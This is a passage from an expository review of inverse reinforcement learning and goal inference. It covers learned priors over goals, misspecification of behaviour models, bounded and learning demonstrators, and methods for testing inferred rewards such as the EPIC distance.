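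A shot has a power from 1 to 100 per cent and an angle from 0 to 359 degrees, so there are 36,000 possible shots. This is few enough to try them all:

1. Run every possible shot through the goal's program to see how many points it earns.
2. Blur the scores slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities with a Boltzmann formula.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the participant's shots, and choose the goal with the highest product.

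The method chose among two to eight goals that participants had created for the same level. It was more accurate than chance for every number of candidates and, with four candidates, on every level. Each shot provided modest evidence. On goals the researchers hadn't used to tune the method, the average log-likelihood of a shot was −9.61, compared with −10.49 for a shot picked at random, so the method made a typical shot about 2.4 times as probable as a random one.

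The six shots were enough to beat chance partly because the true goal was always on a short list of candidates. Every candidate had the same prior probability, so the study tested whether programs are a useful language for goals and left a prior over those programs to future work. The method also assumes that participants were trying for the highest score. They often missed, and some may have wanted to demonstrate a range of outcomes.

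### Priors learned from earlier tasks

A modeller who can't say what goals people tend to have may still have records of earlier tasks. The method in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), called MandRIL, uses such records to find a good starting point for the reward function. In its simplest form, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise:

Σ over tasks of L_test(θ − η · ∇L_train(θ))

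L is lower when the reward function makes a task's demonstrations more probable. The expression in brackets is θ after one small adjustment, of size η, to fit a few demonstrations, and L_test is the loss of the adjusted reward on other demonstrations of the same task. The learner therefore favors a θ that can fit a task well after seeing only a little data. This acts as a prior because a few small adjustments can't take the reward far from where it started. If the people in earlier tasks all had puddle penalties near 4, the learner starts near 4 and may need only one or two choices to fit the next person. If that person enjoys puddles, starting near 4 is worse than having no learned starting point.

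MandRIL needs demonstrations of the earlier tasks, and these can be expensive. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, avoid this by letting the learner practise. Their method, BASIS, first uses ordinary reinforcement learning to solve several tasks in a simulator, where it can see the rewards. It learns to write each reward and each action's value as a product:

reward = φ(s, a) · w and Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

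The features φ are the same for all tasks, and ψ is the discounted total of those features that the agent expects to collect later. Only the short list of weights, w, differs between tasks. Given demonstrations of a new goal, BASIS starts with the average w from the practice tasks, then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable under Boltzmann rationality.

In one test, BASIS first learned to collect one kind of fruit at a time, then learned from demonstrations by an expert with an 80 per cent preference for red fruit and 20 per cent for orange. In two others, it inferred the preferred speed, lane and following distance of simulated drivers. In all three tests, it beat the best results of three comparison methods with at most about a third as many demonstrations. In the fruit test, it predicted rewards better after 100 demonstrations than the others did after 1,000. Even so,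 after 10,000 demonstrations its policy scored 25 points, compared with the expert's 40.

The division into features and weights must have contributed to the saving too, because a version of BASIS without practice matched or beat the comparison methods on the fruit and highway tasks. Practice was essential only on a more complex roundabout task, where the version without it did poorly.

The test goals were also new mixtures of things the learner had practised. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrations. If no practice task rewarded ripeness, φ is not trained to represent it, and BASIS may attribute an expert's preference for ripe fruit to colour.

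### Goals proposed by a language model

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people do and why, so they can provide a prior without practice tasks. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to suggest what a person was trying to do in one to three demonstrations. Each suggestion is a short Python program that finds the relevant objects in a new scene and outputs a goal, with any intermediate steps and constraints. For example, one program's goal is to put the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size.

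A planner then scores each program in three ways. It checks whether the demonstration satisfies the program's goal, searches for other ways to reach that goal to see whether any detour was necessary, and estimates how unlikely the demonstration would be under a looser goal. Suppose only 1 in 50 of the ordinary ways to put a mug on a coaster keeps the mug upright throughout. A demonstration that keeps it upright favours "on the coaster, kept upright" over "on the coaster" by about 50 to 1, and three such demonstrations favour it by about 125,000 to 1. The language model then uses the scores to revise its suggestions, and the cycle repeats.

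Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 tasks in a two-dimensional world, such as moving the circles to one corner if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't. The table shows how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
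| Including conditions and counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

The planner's scores made the extra demonstrations useful. Without the scores, two more demonstrations hardly helped on the spatial tasks. On the tasks with conditions and counting, the language model alone rarely proposed a plausible explanation, so it gained little even when Zandonati and colleagues accepted a correct answer anywhere among its ten best guesses.

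They then used recordings of a person operating a robot arm by remote control in four long tidying and sorting tasks. The method found the right program for three of the four tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three. In new scenes, the robot's planned behaviour met the person's goal in 42 per cent of cases after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations was 10 per cent. These figures exclude physical failures such as dropped objects. Four tasks are also too few to estimate how often the method would work in an ordinary kitchen.

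If the language model never generates the right program, the planner can only choose among wrong ones, and it may give one of them a probability close to 1. The planner in these tests could only pick up, move and place objects, which rules out a goal like wiping the table. The prior is also fixed, because the robot can't update the language model with what it learns about its owner. If she arranges mugs by who gave them to her, the robot won't work out her rule, however often she demonstrates it.

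In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model both proposes an agent's possible preferences and judges which actions each would lead to. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) introduces ROTE, which has a language model write programs that model the behaviour directly, then weighs them with Bayes' theorem. This avoids assuming a particular planner, but a program can predict every step a person takes without representing what they want. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) considers using language models to generate the options a person was choosing between, which can strongly affect the inference. For example, turning down a lift is stronger evidence that someone wanted to avoid it if the alternative was a long walk in the rain than if it was a bus.

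### Inferring values from other values

All of these priors still need behaviour that bears on the goal in question. Many things that people care about never come up. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people have never had occasion to demonstrate. He argues that an AI system could infer such values from others it already knows, because people value many things as means to something else. His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

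V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here, r(o) is the value of outcome o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is how much o changes the probability the person assigns to x.

Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she gets nothing out of the injection itself. If a learner isn't told how bad flu is for her, but is told that the appointment is a nuisance worth −3, her decision to go suggests that flu is worth −20 or worse. The learner can then predict that she would put up with a small nuisance for anything else she believes prevents flu, without having seen her do it.

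A learner that only attaches a reward to being vaccinated can't make this prediction, and might offer her a second, useless dose. De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL's usual reward functions leave out why a person values something, and that representing the person's beliefs about cause and effect would preserve it.

The method could greatly reduce the data a learner needs, since one observed choice can inform predictions about situations that have never occurred, including new kinds of catastrophe. But de Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula, not an experiment. The learner needs to know Miriam's beliefs as well as her values, and a mistake about either affects everything it infers from them. If her employer required the vaccination, the learner can infer little from her decision about how much she minds flu. The formula also does not specify r(o), so the learner still needs a prior over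 what people value for its own sake. For example, somebody who keeps scorpions because she finds them beautiful values them for a reason that the learner could not infer from her concern for her health.

What a person wants can also depend on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it has little effect on his health. A learner with the right model of him can work out both that he wants a cigarette and that he wouldn't if he knew the risks. But the model can't determine which of these preferences an AI system should act on.

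## Assumptions about how goals lead to actions

A learner with a good prior over goals can still infer the wrong goal if its model of how people act is wrong. Suppose the person in the corridor wants a book. They rarely drink coffee, so the learner gives the library a prior of 0.9. But the person has misread the floor plan and thinks the library is at the west end, so they set off west, towards the café. The learner assumes that people know where things are, so each step multiplies the odds for the café by 7.4. The probability of the café rises to 0.86 after two steps and to more than 0.999 after five. More data makes the inference worse, even though the true goal is on the learner's list and has the higher prior.

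This is misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the process that produced the data. Most of what researchers know about its effects on goal inference comes from theorems and simulations, because in those they know the true goal.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong each standard behaviour model can be before it misleads a learner with unlimited data. The person turns a true reward function R* into a policy by some process g. The learner assumes a process f instead, and returns a reward function R that would produce the same policy under f:

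f(R) = g(R*)

The model tolerates the error if R is always close enough to R*. "Close enough" can mean that R and R* have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None (the order can be wrong even if the model is correct) |
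| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality is clearly the safest of the three, but its lenient guarantee doesn't cover people who behave as the causal entropy model describes. These people gain something from keeping their choices random, so they may often pick a slightly worse action that leaves more options open later. A learner that assumes either model can therefore go wrong if the other is true.

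A wrong β does no harm as long as the learner can rescale the rewards. Ada went round nine of ten puddles, which at β = 1 gave a puddle penalty of 4.2 and a step penalty of 1. A learner that assumes β = 2 will halve both numbers, and Ada will still seem willing to walk 4.2 extra steps to avoid a puddle. But if the modeller has fixed the step penalty at 1, the learner will infer a puddle penalty of 3.1 from the same choices, and a robot that uses it won't walk four extra steps to avoid a puddle, although Ada would. Fixing the step penalty is a prior over reward functions, even though it looks like a convention, and here it lets the error in β change what the robot does.

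### Small errors in the discount factor or the rules

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong rules for the environment, even by the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate (2023) supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would at least give a nearly correct reward function, but left the question for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that it need not. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank policies in the same order) to 1 (the opposite order), and almost any two are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models guarantees a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true reward functions, so in the worst case the learned one is no better than one picked at random.

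The cause is potential shaping, as it was for the robot with the shaped café reward, and a large enough potential makes even a tiny error in the discount factor matter. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner can give the library a potential of 1,000 and every other square a potential of 0 without changing how well the reward fits. This adds a reward of 990 for entering the library and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 one step later is worth 990 now, so the two cancel. At 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so the visit has a net gain of 10. A robot that combines this reward with the person's real discount factor will go to the library and stay there, even if the person only ever wanted coffee. With an error of 0.001, a potential of 10,000 would have the same effect.

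Errors in the rules cause similar trouble. If the learner's rules give each step west a 1% chance of ending in a slip, it can assign slips a reward of 9,900 and ordinary steps −100, for an average of zero per step. If the true chance is 2%, the average is +100, so walking west appears highly rewarding.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these results are less alarming for a learner with good information about what rewards look like. No sensible prior would favour a potential of 1,000 in a corridor where each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some set of likely ones with probability 0.95, and the learner always picks from that set. If the behaviour model is robust to the error within the set, the learner's answer is good with probability at least 0.95. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition carries any reward, because the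 discount factor then doesn't change which policies are best.

With two rewards, the discount factor matters again, and even ordinary errors can affect what we infer. Suppose somebody walks past one café to reach a better one 20 steps further on. They must value the second café at least 1.2 times as much as the first if their discount factor is 0.99, and at least 2.8 times as much if it is 0.95. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary quite widely.

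They also proved that no continuous behaviour model, including Boltzmann rationality, guarantees a good answer when the learner's estimate of the policy is slightly wrong. Somebody who loses only 0.001 of reward per step moves towards their goal with probability 0.5005 at β = 1, so it would take about a million steps to tell whether they want the café or the library. The problem is much milder for people with clear preferences. If a person steps west 88 per cent of the time and the learner estimates 87 per cent, the inferred difference in value between the two actions falls only from 2.0 to 1.9.

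### A person who misreads the map

The person who misread the floor plan was planning sensibly, but with the wrong layout in mind. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) study this kind of mistake in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They call a person's mental version of a task a construal. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she will buy her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will wrongly conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

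Rane and colleagues simulated this in mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of squares. Nobody could cross the dark squares, but some blocks also had light squares, called notches, that let people through. Some demonstrators understood notches, while others walked round the whole block. Each demonstrator walked through three mazes.

The hard case is a demonstrator who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. In one maze, they can reach the pink goal without using a notch, so they go there. In the other two, they think blocks close off the pink goal, so they settle for yellow. A learner that infers only the reward and assumes the demonstrator plans with the true map confidently concludes that they prefer yellow.

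The repair is to infer the reward function R and the construal T together:

P(R, T | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T) × P(R, T)

A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a demonstrator who thinks both goals are reachable goes to the preferred one with probability 0.95, and a demonstrator who sees a way only to the yellow one always goes there. The table gives the probability that the demonstrator ends up at each goal, ignoring the route.

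| Preference and construal | First maze: pink | Second maze: yellow | Third maze: yellow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink, understands notches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Yellow, understands notches | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Pink, doesn't understand | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Yellow, doesn't understand | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

A reward-only learner compares just the first two rows and gives yellow a probability of 0.95. A joint learner with equal priors over all four rows gives pink a probability of 0.91. If the person saw no way to reach pink, their two trips to yellow don't show which of the two they prefer, so the first maze determines the joint learner's result.

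The joint learner needs a prior over misunderstandings as well as goals. If its prior is that only one person in 20 fails to understand notches, the probability of pink drops to 0.52, and at one in 100 it drops to 0.21. In the real mazes the route provides more evidence, since a person who walks all the way round a useful notch has probably not understood it. Rane and colleagues' joint model inferred the right preference in the hard case, and did about as well as the reward-only model when the demonstrator understood notches.

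They also showed the same demonstrations to 100 people and asked which goal each demonstrator preferred. In the hard case, 70 per cent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the reward-only model, but these figures seem to rest on only four cases. Participants had read in the instructions that a person who overlooks the notches may think a goal is out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about a misunderstanding once somebody has pointed it out, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

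The joint model benefited in the same way, because the list of construals included the right one. Rane and colleagues accept that a short hand-written list wouldn't be enough for real situations, which have countless features a person might overlook.

They also give a formula for the most that ignoring construals can cost:

difference in value ≤ γ · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (mismatch between the real and imagined rules)

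The mismatch is 0 if the two sets of rules agree and 2 if, for some action, they predict completely different outcomes. The formula is informative only when the mismatch is small. With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, total values lie between −10 and 10, so no two can differ by more than 20. If a person mistakes an open notch for a wall, the mismatch is 2 and the formula's upper limit on the difference is 180.

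### People who don't plan far enough ahead

Someone who knows the whole map can still get stuck. In the game Doors, Keys & Gems, each key opens one door and is then used up. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its first key on the nearest door when it needed to collect two more keys first. A Boltzmann learner compares every action with a perfect plan, so it can treat this mistake only as random error.

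In Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, the agent is instead a planner that stops thinking early:

1. It draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it will consider.
2. It searches for a plan. The chance of exploring a state is proportional to exp(−f / T), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining distance, and T sets how random the search is.
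3. When the budget runs out, it carries out the partial plan it has.
4. When that plan ends, or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

Sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) uses this model to infer goals. It keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, and it occasionally replaces poor guesses with new ones. Ordinary Bayesian IRL has to work out the best action for every possible goal before it starts, which is slow. In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for Bayesian IRL.

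Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL in four games. The ordinary version couldn't finish its calculations in the larger games, so we can learn little about its behaviour model from its low scores there. The other version was given the demonstrations in advance, which no real observer would have, so it could focus its calculations on the states in them. The table shows results three quarters of the way through a demonstration.

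| Game (possible goals) | Right goal ranked first: SIPS | Ordinary IRL | IRL with advance sight | Probability of the right goal: SIPS | IRL with advance sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Block Words (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

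By this stage, IRL with advance sight ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS in all four games, though SIPS had been ahead in three of them after a quarter of the demonstration. Much of SIPS's practical advantage therefore comes from faster computation. SIPS was also more confident in the right goal in three games, possibly because the IRL versions assumed very noisy agents. If reaching a goal gives a one-time reward of 1, then with the discount factor of 0.9 and the noise setting used here, a step in the right direction multiplies the odds by at most about 1.2. A higher β, which assumes less noise, might have narrowed the gap in confidence.

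The stronger evidence for the planning model comes from human observers. Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten demonstrations, six of which contained poor or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of IRL. In one demonstration, the agent went past a key it needed and had to come back for it. People and SIPS both switched to the right gem when the agent turned round, but IRL continued to favour the wrong one. Under IRL's model, an agent can undo its own steps by chance, so the turn was only weak evidence about the goal.

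SIPS was less accurate when the agent planned differently from the way it assumed. In Doors, Keys & Gems, it ranked the right goal first in 73 per cent of cases when the agent matched its model, but in 53 per cent when the agent gave up searching much sooner. In Block Words, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agent judged distances by a cruder rule. With demonstrations by five people, it ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of cases in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73 per cent in Block Words. These results are well above chance, but they come from only five people and two games, and the list of possible goals was short and complete.

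### People who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that the person's policy stays the same throughout, but somebody new to a task gets better at it. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model a demonstrator who starts with no idea what any action is worth. After each demonstration, the person updates an estimate for every action they took:

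new estimate = (N × old estimate + latest result) / (N + 1)

N is the number of earlier tries. The person then chooses actions according to the Boltzmann formula, using these estimates instead of the true values.

Changes in behaviour can reveal more than steady behaviour does. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana at random. Somebody who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer learns nothing about their taste in fruit. A newcomer presses the first button and gets an apple. If they like apples (worth 1 to them) and not bananas (worth −1), they will now value that button more and press it again with probability 0.73 at β = 1. If their tastes are reversed, the probability is 0.27.

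The same effect can even resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four candidate reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour in a person who has finished learning. The observer could never tell the four apart by watching such a person, but became practically certain of the right one over 500 demonstrations from someone who was still learning, with β = 5. This is because the shaped rewards differ at individual steps, and a person who is still learning reacts to each reward as they receive it.

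The observer gains this information only if it correctly assumes that the person is learning. Giles and Chan tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the true one had a prior probability of 4 per cent. When the observer wrongly assumed a fixed policy, the probability of the true reward was barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. The observer did equally badly when it assumed learning but the policy was fixed. Errors about the details of the learning process did less damage. One parameter sets how far the person relies on the whole outcome of a demonstration instead of on the next step alone. When its true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

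Late demonstrations misled the observer less than early ones, because by then the person behaved much as a fixed policy predicts. But the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrations, so the early ones still bias its answer. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. They tested only simulated demonstrators and always gave the observer the correct β.

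### Learning the biases from data

Each of these models corrects one kind of error, and correcting for the wrong kind can make things worse. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give the example of a student who allows a month for a two-week paper and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that they enjoy writing at night. A robot trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

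Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to let the data reveal the bias. They trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner and the reward function together without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made some. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in all similar environments. They then added one of two further assumptions:

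- **Known rewards.** The learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those, then keeps the planner fixed while it infers the rewards in the rest.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The learner first trains the planner to imitate a perfect agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the demonstrators also made random errors. Each method received 8,000 policies, and in the known-rewards version 7,000 of them came with the reward function. Each score is the share of the best possible reward that an agent earns by planning with the inferred reward function.

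| Method | Average of all 12 | Perfect demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learned planner, known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 72% | 98% | 9% |

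Learning the planner beat assuming one when the method used a network in both cases. But the network only approximates a planner, and Shah and colleagues stress that the approximation does more harm than learning the bias does good. The last row supports them for demonstrators without random errors, where the exact planner scored higher than the known-rewards method on all six despite not accounting for their biases. With random errors, it scored lower on five of the six, often by a huge margin. So in these grids, missing a bias did little damage compared with expecting too few random errors. The measure partly explains this, since an agent earns most of the reward once it has identified the best square, and a biased demonstrator often reaches that square eventually.

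The method with neither assumption earned almost nothing with the rewards it inferred, but it predicted behaviour better than the others. On new maps with the same rewards, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version with a near-optimal start.

In an interview with Filan, Shah said that he couldn't state the first assumption formally. A single planner could produce any set of behaviours if it may follow a different rule on every map. The method actually relies on the planner being simple, which it gets from neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. The near-optimal start also acts as a prior, but nobody chose its strength. Filan pointed out that this strength depends on the length of training and the step size, and Shah agreed that an explicit penalty for moving away from the optimal planner might have been easier to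 control.

### Using labels to assume less

The known-rewards version requires knowing exactly what a person wanted on thousands of occasions, and Supervised Reward Inference also depends on cases with known rewards.

GRAIL, a method from 2026, learns a policy for each candidate goal and can then compare a new demonstration with each one. These policies can include habits that no planner would produce. Suppose labelled walks show that 40 per cent of people going to the library take their first step west to look at a noticeboard, and that 95 per cent of people going to the café take their first step west. A first step west then multiplies the odds for the café by about 2.4, whereas under the Boltzmann formula it would have multiplied them by 7.4.

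This approach needs more data as the number of goals grows. To estimate that 40 per cent to within about 10 percentage points, a learner needs around 24 labelled walks to the library. For 30 destinations it would need more than 700, unless it could apply what it learned about one destination to another. It also cannot recognise a goal for which it has no policy, so it would mistake somebody who comes to mend the lights for an unusual library visitor.

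Labels therefore replace assumptions about how people plan with the assumption that the labelled cases are accurate and typical. If the labelled walks all come from people who know the building, the learner will still infer the wrong goal for a newcomer who pictures the floor plan backwards. But a researcher can check for this by stopping a few newcomers and asking where they think they are going.

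## How a prior over goals is tested

One way to check a learner's inferences is to stop a few newcomers and ask where they are going. The five main kinds of test need different information and support different conclusions.

| Test | What the researcher needs | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recover a known reward from simulated behaviour | A program whose reward function the researcher wrote | The method works when its assumptions hold |
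| Predict held-out behaviour | More recordings from the same setting | The learner has captured how people behave in that setting |
| Predict behaviour after the environment changes | Recordings from before and after the change | The inferred goal still explains behaviour after a change of that kind |
| Match human observers | People's judgements of the same behaviour | The learner interprets behaviour as people do |
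| Match the actor's own goal | An instruction to the actor, or the actor's report | The learner finds the goal, if the actor followed the instruction or reported truthfully |

The maze experiments compared learners with human observers, and the virtual-room experiment compared inferred rewards with the students' instructions. The researcher knows the reward function for certain only in a simulation, because people may add their own goals to an instruction, and their reports can be mistaken or untrue.

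### Changing only the prior

One method may score better than another for reasons other than its prior, because the two usually differ in several ways. To isolate the prior's effect, a researcher can run the same learner twice on the same demonstrations and change only the prior, keeping the behaviour model, list of goals and inference algorithm fixed. Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse study came close to this, but Zhu and colleagues' comparison of switching and gradually changing goals in mice did not.

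If the researcher refits the parameter β for each prior, part of the error from a poor prior will show up as a lower β instead of a worse score, as happened with the single-goal prior in the maze. If the researcher fixes β at the value that suits one prior, the other is at a disadvantage. It is safer to report results with β refitted and with β fixed.

The result of a test also depends on the amount of data. Suppose Ada is already in the café when Ben sets off from the middle square of the corridor. Three learners differ only in the prior probability they assign to Ben having the same goal as Ada. The table shows the probability each learner assigns to the café being Ben's goal when he does want coffee, averaged over the mistakes he might make at β = 1.

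| Prior that Ben shares Ada's goal | Before he moves | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

If Ben wants a book instead, the top and bottom rows swap places. After one step, the prior of 0.9 gains 0.14 over the even prior when it is right and loses 0.39 when it is wrong, so by this measure it has to be right about three times in four to be worth using. A researcher who used only ten-step walks would find almost no difference between the priors, and one who tested only cases where Ben copied Ada would miss the harm. A fair test varies the number of steps or demonstrations and includes cases where the prior is false.

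### Simulated data that suit the learner

Researchers who test a prior in simulation often unintentionally leave out the cases where it is false. They write a model in which goals come from a prior and actions come from goals, generate data from it, and then fit the same model to the data. When the data come from the model that a Bayesian learner assumes, no other learner can have a higher expected log-likelihood on new data. If the program makes Ben share Ada's goal nine times in ten, the learner with a prior of 0.9 will predict best on average, regardless of how often real people share goals.

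This kind of test can still reveal errors in the code and show how many demonstrations a method needs. It provides no evidence that the assumptions fit people, and some evidence suggests they don't. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard behaviour models. A more demanding simulation generates data from each of several models and fits every model to every dataset, so each learner is also tested on data generated under assumptions different from its own.

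### A closed door

Held-out behaviour is a better test than simulated data because the researcher doesn't choose how the person acts. But two priors can predict that behaviour equally well and still lead to different conclusions about what the person wants.

Suppose the café and the newspaper kiosk stand side by side behind a door at the west end of the corridor. Two learners consider only these two goals, have the same recordings and use β = 1, but one gives the café a prior of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Any given walk to the door has the same probability under both goals, so the recordings don't change either learner's probabilities for the goals, and both learners give each new step west a probability of 0.88.

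Then builders close the door. People can still reach the café by a staircase at the east end, and the kiosk by a side passage at the west end.

| | Learner that expects coffee drinkers | Learner that expects newspaper readers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the café after any number of walks to the open door | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average log-likelihood per step on held-out walks, door open | −0.37 | −0.37 |
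| Probability of a first step east, door closed | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the café after three steps east | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

The person wants coffee and takes the stairs. Three steps on the new map are enough to correct the wrong prior, which ten thousand walks on the old map could not do. The researcher therefore has to score each learner's predictions before that learner sees any walks on the new map. If a robot had used the second learner's inference to go ahead and place the order on the first morning, it would have gone to the kiosk by mistake.

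The test works only if people with different goals would act differently after the change. If the staircase led to both the café and the kiosk, the two learners would still make the same predictions. The person also has to know about the change, because somebody who hasn't heard about the staircase may walk west to the closed door and appear to want a newspaper.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with three destinations. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that they prefer A to C and C to B, a robot will correctly go to A when it can. If A becomes unreachable, the robot will go to C, the person's last choice.

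Some recent work measures how well a method predicts behaviour separately from how well it recovers the goals behind it. *DIML* (2026) infers the payoffs of several agents that are learning from one another. It measures how well the method predicts held-out actions, how far the inferred payoffs are from the true ones, and how well the method predicts behaviour after a change in how the agents learn. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses different measures for how closely a policy imitates the expert and for the error in the inferred reward.

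### Comparing two reward functions

When the true reward function is available, subtracting it from the learned one can be a very misleading test. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward function by a large positive number changes its values without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values differs very little from its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Potential shaping can also change a reward function's values without changing its ranking of policies.

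Suppose there are only two rooms, the café and the library. At each step a person either stays or moves to the other room, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first reward function in the table gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the café. The second is the same function, shaped with a potential of 10 on the café.

| Step | Café | Café, shaped | Café, but each move costs 1 | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
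| Café to café | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Café to library | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |
| Library to café | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Library to library | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Average raw difference from "Café"* | *0* | *5* | *0.5* | *1* |
| *EPIC distance from "Café"* | *0* | *0* | *0.38* | *1* |

The raw difference between the café reward and its shaped version is five times the difference between the café reward and the library reward, even though the shaped version produces the same behaviour as the café reward.

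The last row uses a distance that Gleave and colleagues call Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two stages. The first turns each reward function R into a canonical form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · (average reward of a random step from s′) − (average reward of a random step from s) − γ · (average reward of a random step from anywhere)

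Under the shaped function, the average reward for a random step is −5 from the café, 5 from the library, and 0 across both places. The canonical reward for staying in the café is therefore 0 + 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, and for moving from the library to the café it is 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5. The other two steps each have a canonical reward of −0.5. The original function gives the same four canonical rewards.

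The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over some set of steps and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

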